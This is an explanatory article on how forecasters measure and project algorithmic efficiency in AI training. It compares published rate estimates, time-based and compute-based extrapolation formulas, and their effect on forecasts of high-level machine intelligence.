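# Extrapolating algorithmic efficiency in AI: over time or with compute, and how races and AI-assisted research change the rate

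## What algorithmic efficiency is and how forecasters project it

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is the performance a developer gets from a fixed amount of computation. It rises when researchers reach the same result with less computation, such as by improving the network design or training procedure. If a new method doubles algorithmic efficiency, a $5 million training run produces as good a model as a $10 million run did with the old method.

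Forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore requires projecting both how much computation developers will be able to buy and how efficiently they will use it. Efficiency is harder to project because it can't be measured directly and forecasters disagree about what drives it. Some assume it will keep improving at its past rate over time. Others tie its improvement to growth in computing power, so if that growth slows, efficiency gains slow too. Under either approach, a race between developers or AI assistance with research could speed up the gains.

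### Training compute and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes using examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Developers also use a good deal of computation for experiments to find better algorithms. Forecasters count this research compute separately.

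Performance improves with training compute in a regular way, which researchers describe with scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law of this form:

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. L₀ is the lower limit on loss for any model, and the other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data. Both errors shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow, so each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

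Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures how well a raw language model compresses the information in text, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. An efficiency estimate based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out whatever developers gain in the second stage.

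On a graph of performance against compute, a better algorithm moves the whole curve to the left, because each level of performance takes less compute to reach. The horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one is the gain in efficiency.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers used to report progress as higher scores, regardless of how much compute a run used. Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that such scores are hard to compare. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are five-point gains. They instead held performance constant at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. GoogLeNet needed about eleven times fewer passes through the training images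 than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so it needed 4.3 times less compute overall.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the method can only measure progress after some system has reached the chosen level, so it leaves out the progress that made the level attainable. They thought this omitted progress was probably the larger part.

The unit for such comparisons is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match what a better algorithm achieves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for it:

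1. Train a model with compute C under the old method and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C under the new method and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with almost every task, while giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic.

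A developer would calculate the efficiency gain between model generations in much the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model, which uses newer algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

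Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed starting point. In the same example, the company used three times as much physical compute, and each unit did the work of 3.3 units under the 2025 algorithms, so effective compute rose tenfold. The two factors multiply because the better algorithm applies to every unit of the larger budget. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for 2012 to 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called the estimate speculative. One weakness is that the 25-fold gain was measured only on image classification, while the largest runs of 2018 included systems that played games.

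A single number for the efficiency gain assumes that the old and new curves stay the same distance apart at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f is flat, a student with little compute gets the same gain from the innovation as a large laboratory. The innovation is scale-dependent if f rises with C, and part of the measured progress then comes from using an existing idea with more compute.

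Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the term "software efficiency" for much the same quantity. It estimates this by separating capability gains due to better software from those due to more training compute.

### The rule in the 2021 model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out one of the more explicit rules for projecting algorithmic efficiency. Its members wanted to map disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and turn the map into software that accepts probabilities and other numbers. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers topics from reasoning by analogy to AI takeover scenarios. The rule for algorithms is in the part on timelines, which Daniel Eth (2021) shared as *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*. The team described the version in its series of posts, *Modeling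 Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, as preliminary.

The event being forecast is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The project defined HLMI as machines that, alone or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can learn them quickly by human standards. This is a high bar because those tasks include the work of managers, scientists and company founders. The team chose the term over "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" AI because many people associate those phrases with contested assumptions. AI that falls short of this bar but can already help with research is called pre-HLMI AI, which includes every system in use today.

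The model contains several routes to HLMI, and efficiency matters most on the one that continues present-day deep learning with ordinary improvements. On that route, HLMI arrives in the first year developers have both suitable data and enough compute. The available compute is a leading project's budget divided by the price of computation. The required compute is estimated from a weighted set of rough analogies. One estimates the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another extrapolates current systems' benchmark scores. Algorithmic progress then lowers the compute requirement. If HLMI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the starting year's algorithms, a hundredfold gain in efficiency reduces that to 10²⁸. The model treats the data requirement separately, and efficiency gains don't lower it.

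By default, the rule estimates the size of that reduction by extrapolating past improvements over time. If the forecaster judges that hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress, the rule extrapolates those improvements against hardware instead, using the compute available to an HLMI project as the proxy. It then raises the estimate if developers are racing to HLMI, on the assumption that a race draws more investment into algorithms, or if the forecaster expects pre-HLMI AI to speed up the research.

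The proxy, available compute, reflects more than hardware. It is a budget divided by the price of compute, so it rises when investors provide more money, even if chips do not improve. A forecaster who extrapolates algorithmic efficiency with compute therefore ties it to funding as well as to engineering.

The same question about hardware comes up elsewhere in the model. One of its cruder methods ignores the details of AI and estimates the chance of success from how often ambitious scientific projects succeed, with that chance declining the longer people have tried. The forecaster measures the effort so far in years by default, or in doublings of compute if hardware is the main driver. In the second case, a levelling-off of compute moves the forecast for HLMI very far into the future.

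### Two formulas

The project stated its rule in words. The natural way to write the default, time-based extrapolation is

A(t) = A₀·exp(gt)

where A₀ is efficiency at the start, t is the number of years since then and g is a constant growth rate. Efficiency doubles every 0.693/g years. Ho and colleagues built this assumption into their measurements: in their equations the effective size of a model and of its dataset grows exponentially with the publication date, whatever happens to compute. Their central estimate was a doubling of effective compute from better algorithms about every eight months.

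Compute-based extrapolation replaces the calendar with compute:

A = A₀·(C/C₀)^η

C₀ is the starting compute, and the exponent η is about the percentage by which efficiency rises when compute rises by one percent. If η is 0.5, efficiency doubles when compute quadruples.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a relation of this kind from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Let E be research compute. They suppose that efficiency improves at the rate

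dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ how strongly extra experiments raise the output of research. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise in step, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research compute. If developers keep research compute and training compute in a constant ratio, λ/β is the exponent η. The relation holds after a period of adjustment, which Whitfill and colleagues put at a matter of months while compute is growing as fast as it has been.

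The derivation assumes that experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues leave research staff, human or artificial, out of the main equation. They acknowledge that this omission rules out, by assumption, self-sustaining acceleration through software alone.

While compute grows at a constant rate, the two formulas give the same answer. If C = C₀·exp(kt), the second becomes A₀·exp(ηkt), which is the first with g equal to ηk. Because compute has grown steadily, the historical record gives little evidence for choosing between them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and they suggest that this steady growth, more than the passage of time, may explain the steady improvement in algorithms.

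The formulas give different forecasts once compute growth changes. Suppose, for illustration, that compute quadrupled and efficiency doubled every year in the past, so that η is 0.5, and that HLMI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run.

| Future growth of compute per year | Efficiency gain after 5 years, time-based | Efficiency gain after 5 years, compute-based | Years to a millionfold rise in effective compute, time-based | Years to a millionfold rise in effective compute, compute-based |
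|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 32 | 181 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Fourfold (as before) | 32 | 32 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Twofold | 32 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| None | 32 | 1 | 19.9 | never |

Slower growth in physical compute slows progress under both formulas, since physical compute is one of the two factors multiplied together. Under the compute-based formula, it also slows gains in algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast when AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. Simply extending the trend gave 2029, while their model gave 2033.

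The table also shows that the two formulas give nearly the same date for HLMI if compute grows faster, because HLMI arrives before the curves have had time to diverge. Slower growth leaves the dates years apart, so the choice of formula matters most to a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow.

### Raising the baseline

The last step of the 2021 rule is an upward adjustment, but it is unclear whether this applies to the level of efficiency or to its growth rate. If efficiency doubles every year, the baseline gain after five years is 32-fold. Raising the level by 50% makes the gain 48-fold, while raising the growth rate by 50%, to 1.5 doublings a year, makes it 181-fold.

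In the project's model, a race also enlarges budgets, so the right adjustment for a race depends on the extrapolation method. Under time-based extrapolation, the larger budget doesn't affect algorithmic efficiency, so the adjustment must account for the race's whole effect. Under compute-based extrapolation, the larger budget already raises efficiency through C, so applying the full adjustment as well would count part of the effect of the extra spending twice.

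AI assistance with research fits the model even less well because the software is acyclic, meaning that no result can feed back into an earlier step. The team acknowledged that feedback loops were a weakness and gave the omitted effect of pre-HLMI AI on economic output as an example. Such assistance is also a feedback loop, since better AI speeds up work on algorithms and better algorithms produce better AI. The forecaster therefore has to choose the amount of help beforehand and enter it as an assumption.

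An estimate of the speed-up based on today's tools can therefore be badly off. Suppose AI currently makes algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the speed-up stays at 1.2 for five years, the 32-fold gain becomes 64-fold. If it rises steadily to 3 over the same period, the gain is about 1,450-fold. How much it rises depends partly on the efficiency gained along the way, so a forecaster has to calculate the two together, year by year.

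## Measuring the past rate of algorithmic progress

Both formulas start from a past rate, and published estimates of it range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things, such as the compute needed to train a leading model, the compute a latecomer needs to match one, and the price of running it. A forecast that uses a rate for the wrong quantity can be off by several orders of magnitude after a few years.

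Some researchers report algorithmic progress as a yearly factor, and others as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. A halving time of h months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so a halving time of eight months means efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year.

### Holding performance fixed

Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year. They found much faster progress in translation, where a 2017 system matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost fourfold a year.

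The estimate also depends on the level of performance the researcher chooses, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains. An old design can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so new algorithms look unimportant. At a hard level, the old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress seems to come from new algorithms.

### A scaling law with a time term

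Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a single level by fitting one equation to many models at once. They took the scaling law and let both of its error terms shrink with the publication date:

L = a·e^(−ut)/N^p + b·e^(−vt)/D^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v measure how fast the errors shrink when the model and dataset stay the same size. The team left out the lower limit L₀ because they could not estimate it from their data. One year of progress on the data term has the same effect as multiplying D by e^(v/q), so effective data grows at the rate v/q. Effective model size grows at the rate u/p. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate u/p + v/q. For example, if algorithms doubled effective model size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, they would double effective compute every 8 months.

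Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' losses on three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues have published two intervals for this result. Their March 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which assumes that their preferred equation is correct and covers only how far the answer might vary with the sample of models. The version published at the NeurIPS conference that December pools the results of the different equations they tried, so its interval also covers doubt about which equation is right. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.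 Ho and colleagues label this a 90% interval in the abstract but a 95% interval in the main text.

In the conference version, the preferred equation alone still gave a fairly narrow range of 3.3 to 11.3 months, with a median of 6.1. The preprint also contained an estimate pooled from the ten best equations, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but did not report it in the abstract. The wider interval is better for forecasting because nobody knows which equation is correct. It corresponds to a gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, though the team doubted the fast end.

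Even the central estimate should be used with care over long periods. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies that algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, but the team observed no saving even half that large between any two models in their data. Much of the measured gain may also depend on scale. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of it to innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

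### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, so it can't show the progress behind recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Benchmark scores can, but models soon approach full marks on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that

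score = σ(s·(M − H))

where M is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two, so the researchers can compare systems that never took the same test.

To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that M = k·ln C + b, where C is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. The calculation then has three steps:

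1. Estimate k from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. The average over three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168.
2. Use k to calculate b for the most capable models at each date, leaving out those known to be distilled, meaning that a developer trained them on the outputs of another model. On this measure b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert the rise into compute. Exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

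The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12 and about twentyfold. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Across the families, the plausible range is from no progress to 50-fold a year. The estimate also rises to ninefold if it is based on the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, some of which may lead because of a large budget.

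The pace has probably changed as well. According to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the same method, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The index reflects growth in compute as well as efficiency, so the rate of efficiency gains may not have doubled. The acceleration is still a reason to doubt that the 2012 to 2023 average describes current progress.

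*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, who led both studies, compared the main estimates of gains in training efficiency. Their error bars together ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all stages of training was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He thought the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" but found it reassuring that several different methods all found gains of a few-fold a year or more.

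### Catching up, running costs and speedruns

A government worried about how soon a small group could copy a dangerous model needs to know instead how fast the minimum compute anyone has used to reach a given capability is falling. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, found each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line through those models, then repeated this for a series of scores. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was nearly 60-fold.

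Individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The largest came from a series that begins with Grok 3, for which xAI used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The resulting slope greatly overstates how much algorithms improved in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer summary. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

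The cost of running a model has fallen too. The price of achieving a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, but cheaper chips and competition between sellers accounted for part of the drop. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which many companies can host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a decline of about threefold a year, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts as a measure of running costs. Its similarity to the 2.8-fold estimate for pretraining is a coincidence. Byrnes attributes most of the threefold decline to distillation, because as the best models improve, developers can distil them into small models that perform as well as earlier large ones.

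A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump in efficiency, after which small and large models improve in parallel. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student, so the price of reaching that score keeps falling as long as the teachers improve.

Speedruns offer the clearest records of algorithmic progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The dataset stays the same and contestants publish their code, so anyone can check what changed. By early 2026 they had cut the compute about 30-fold. The competition started from a design much like OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. A 30-fold gain is about 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2, or more than fivefold a year over the two years of the contest.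 The longer period is a fairer basis if contestants began by adding improvements the field had already found. Some of their tricks work only for a model of that size, and the fixed dataset excludes any gain from better text.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model trained on the outputs of Google's language model BERT, shows how much these quantities can differ. According to Ho in the Epoch AI review, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That is a catch-up gain of about 33-fold. If running costs are proportional to the number of parameters, each answer became only about 1.7 times cheaper. There was no gain at the frontier, because BERT had to be trained first and the method would not have produced anything better than BERT for the same budget. A forecaster of HLMI needs the frontier figure, because there is no HLMI yet to distil.

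### Better developers may use more compute, or less

In their 2024 equation, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the result. A leading laboratory has better algorithms than a university group, and a developer who knows how good its algorithms are will consider that when choosing how much compute and data to use.

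Whitfill shows the effect with the data term alone. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's algorithms beat the average for the year. Then

ln L = ln b − q·ln D − v·t − q·ε

The rate of progress is v/q, but the analyst can't observe ε. If developers with better algorithms also collect more text, the fitted effect of D on loss also includes the effect of the better algorithms. This makes the estimate of q too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

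The opposite error is also possible. A developer with much better algorithms may not need a huge dataset to release the leading model, and so may choose a smaller one. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, so the estimate of q is too low and progress looks too fast.

Some evidence supports this second pattern. Ho and colleagues estimated q at about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Because the rate is v divided by q, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the 2024 study overstated the growth rate by a factor of nine. Applying that correction to the whole result would reduce it from 2.8-fold a year to about 1.1-fold. But Whitfill warns that the two values of q could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

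Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The usual method gave 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so the simulations show that the bias could be serious but not how large it is.

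Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately varying the algorithm or the compute and keeping everything else the same. The capability-index estimate partly does this, because Ho, Denain and colleagues measured the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe. Much of Whitfill's objection therefore doesn't apply to it, but it relies on only twelve models.

### Better data or better algorithms

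A developer may need less training text because the algorithm learns more from each page or because the pages are better. The 2024 equation can't separate the two, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged. Researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, and in the Epoch AI review Ho finds the argument persuasive. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, which AI systems write to teach particular skills. They also pay people to do a great deal of work on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

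Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from better text and better training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year.

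Multiplying the two savings overstates their combined effect. Their product is 44, but when Patel and Han changed both the text and the recipe, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that independence evidently does not extend to savings in compute.

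Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance may differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from messy text and needs more of it than strict filtering leaves. Many changes to the recipe matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that does not appear in a small experiment. The benchmarks also favour some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse on them than models trained on the simpler web text of 2019. But the experiment did not include synthetic text or material written by experts, so it may understate what data has contributed at the leading companies.

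How much of a published rate comes from data also depends on how the researcher measured performance. Byrnes points out that better training text helps only a little with predicting a fixed set of Wikipedia articles, but a lot with passing exams that resemble that text. Data should therefore explain less of the eight-month halving time, which is based on loss, than of the sixfold and 16-fold rates, which are based on benchmarks.

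The source of a saving in compute affects how long such savings can continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to what better selection can extract from it. The source also matters in the 2021 model, which treats suitable data as a separate condition for HLMI. A benchmark-based rate already includes some progress on data, which should not be counted again when judging whether suitable data will be available.

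### Hardware use and longer answers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who sees a larger cluster running at the same 60% would already have counted that gain as growth in compute, so multiplying the two would count it twice.

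The available figures suggest that such gains are small over the long run. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed published rates of hardware use: 30% for a system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. In the NanoGPT speedrun, changes that saved time without saving operations contributed only about a 1.1-fold gain. Estimates based on FLOP largely avoid this error because they count operations, regardless of how long the chips take. The error mainly affects rates derived from training costs or from a company's internal record of improvements.

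Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they get better answers partly by using more computation per run. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match early reasoning models. They suggest that roughly half of the benefit comes from the extra training and the rest from the longer reasoning.

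Suppose such a model matches an older model's score after 10²⁴ FLOP of training instead of 10²⁵, but uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer instead of 10¹⁴. Counting only training compute makes it look ten times as efficient, even if its users pay more. The extra running compute cancels the saving after about 4.7 billion answers, which a popular chatbot could give within weeks. Scher found a real case among models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

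The saving in training compute is the relevant figure for forecasting when developers will first be able to train HLMI. Forecasting how many copies they could then run also requires counting the extra compute that longer answers use.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes doubts that algorithms in the narrow sense have improved exponentially. He says he has no experience training language models, and he wrote the post quickly to invite corrections. He sorts the improvements since about 2018 into five kinds.

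| Kind of improvement | Example | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token | Probably less than tenfold since 2018, apart from two large early changes |
| Longer inputs | Methods that reduce the memory a long document takes up | Important, but he gives no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the main calculations | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, or threefold some months later, with a ceiling |
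| Data | Filtering, expert-written examples and distillation | Important, but he gives no general figure |
| New abilities | Reinforcement learning, reasoning and the use of images | Not measurable as efficiency |

The two early changes were the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. A gain of less than tenfold since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below Ho's figures. Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to scale, arguing that developers got more out of those two changes as training runs grew, and that the 2024 study recorded this as continuing progress.

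He checked his account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of four factors:

- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better learning algorithms, 5-fold
- tuning for the hardware, 2.5-fold
- better data, 8-fold.

These factors multiply to exactly 600, but that is weak support for his account, since he measured only the total and chose most of the factors to fit it. Larger gains from algorithms and smaller ones from data could also multiply to 600. The example is more useful for showing that the total can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. A 600-fold fall in seven years is a halving every nine months, which appears to match Ho's result, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Without that, the gain is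 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. On Byrnes's figures, the learning algorithms alone improved by less than 1.3-fold a year.

Byrnes revised the post in response to some of the commenters' objections. One commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that were not tested by Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments Byrnes had relied on. The commenter estimated that one of these, a new method for adjusting the parameters during training, improves efficiency about 2×. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5× to about 10×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study deliberately covered only techniques up to mid-2023.

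The same commenter pointed out that Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark while using about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a large algorithmic gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the result equally well. He added that Gopher was the oldest of the three, which would be odd if algorithms were improving quickly.

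Another commenter objected to the categories themselves. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model do what once took a larger one, so it fits the ordinary definition of an efficiency gain. Synthetic data is also the product of an algorithm. The objection is strong for forecasting HLMI, because a forecaster wants to know how much compute HLMI will take, whatever kind of improvement reduced it. Byrnes's narrow definition is better suited to his main interest, an older dispute about whether researchers quickly come close to the best a given method can do.

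### Choosing a rate

The choice of rate makes a large difference once it compounds. Suppose HLMI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms. After five years, a threefold yearly gain would lower that to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a sixfold gain to about 1.3 × 10²⁶. The 60-fold catch-up rate would lower it to about 10²¹, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A catch-up rate can therefore be badly misleading when applied to a capability no one has reached yet.

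The capability-index rate of about sixfold a year is the closest match for the baseline in the 2021 model, because the project defined HLMI by what a system can do. This rate is so uncertain that a forecaster should also run the calculation at threefold and tenfold.

| What the rate measures | Gain per year | Source | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | A historical comparison from one narrow task |
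| Compute to reach a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | Ho and colleagues | A cautious baseline that leaves out later stages of training |
| Compute to reach a given capability at the frontier | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Ho, Denain and colleagues | The main baseline for HLMI, including gains from data |
| All training improvements, by judgement | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Epoch AI | A fast case for HLMI |
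| Least compute to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | MIRI | How soon others can copy a capability |
| Price of running a model at a given score, after adjusting for hardware | 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, quoted by Byrnes | How many copies a budget will run |
| Compute for a small model with fixed data | 1.6-fold | NanoGPT speedrun records | Progress in algorithms alone, at small scale |
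| Recipe and text together, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (text alone 1.51, recipe alone 1.24) | Patel and Han | Judging how much of a gain comes from data |
| Core learning algorithm since 2018 | About 1.3-fold | Byrnes | A slow case in which gains from data and new kinds of training run out |

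## Projecting the trend over calendar time

Time-based extrapolation assumes that algorithms keep improving by the same factor every year. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose an estimate that measures the right quantity. For HLMI, that is the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.
2. Turn it into a yearly factor, which is 2^(12/h) for a halving time of h months.
3. Raise that factor to the power of the number of years ahead.
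4. Repeat the calculation across the whole range of plausible rates.

The table projects the trend over five years at halving times of 5, 8 and 14 months, which are close to the low end, middle and high end of the range in the 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain after 5 years | Compute for HLMI in 5 years, if it would take 10³⁰ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
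| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 4,096-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 181-fold | 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 19.5-fold | 5.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The longest halving time is 2.8 times the shortest, but the five-year gains differ by a factor of 210.

The projected dates differ less if physical compute keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and HLMI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, HLMI would arrive in 4.2, 5.2 or 6.3 years, depending on the halving time. If physical compute stopped growing today, it would take 8, 13 or 23 years.

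### Carrying the uncertainty through

The three gains in the table average about 1,400-fold, but nearly all of that comes from the fastest case, so a median and a range are more informative. Forecasters usually estimate these by simulation.

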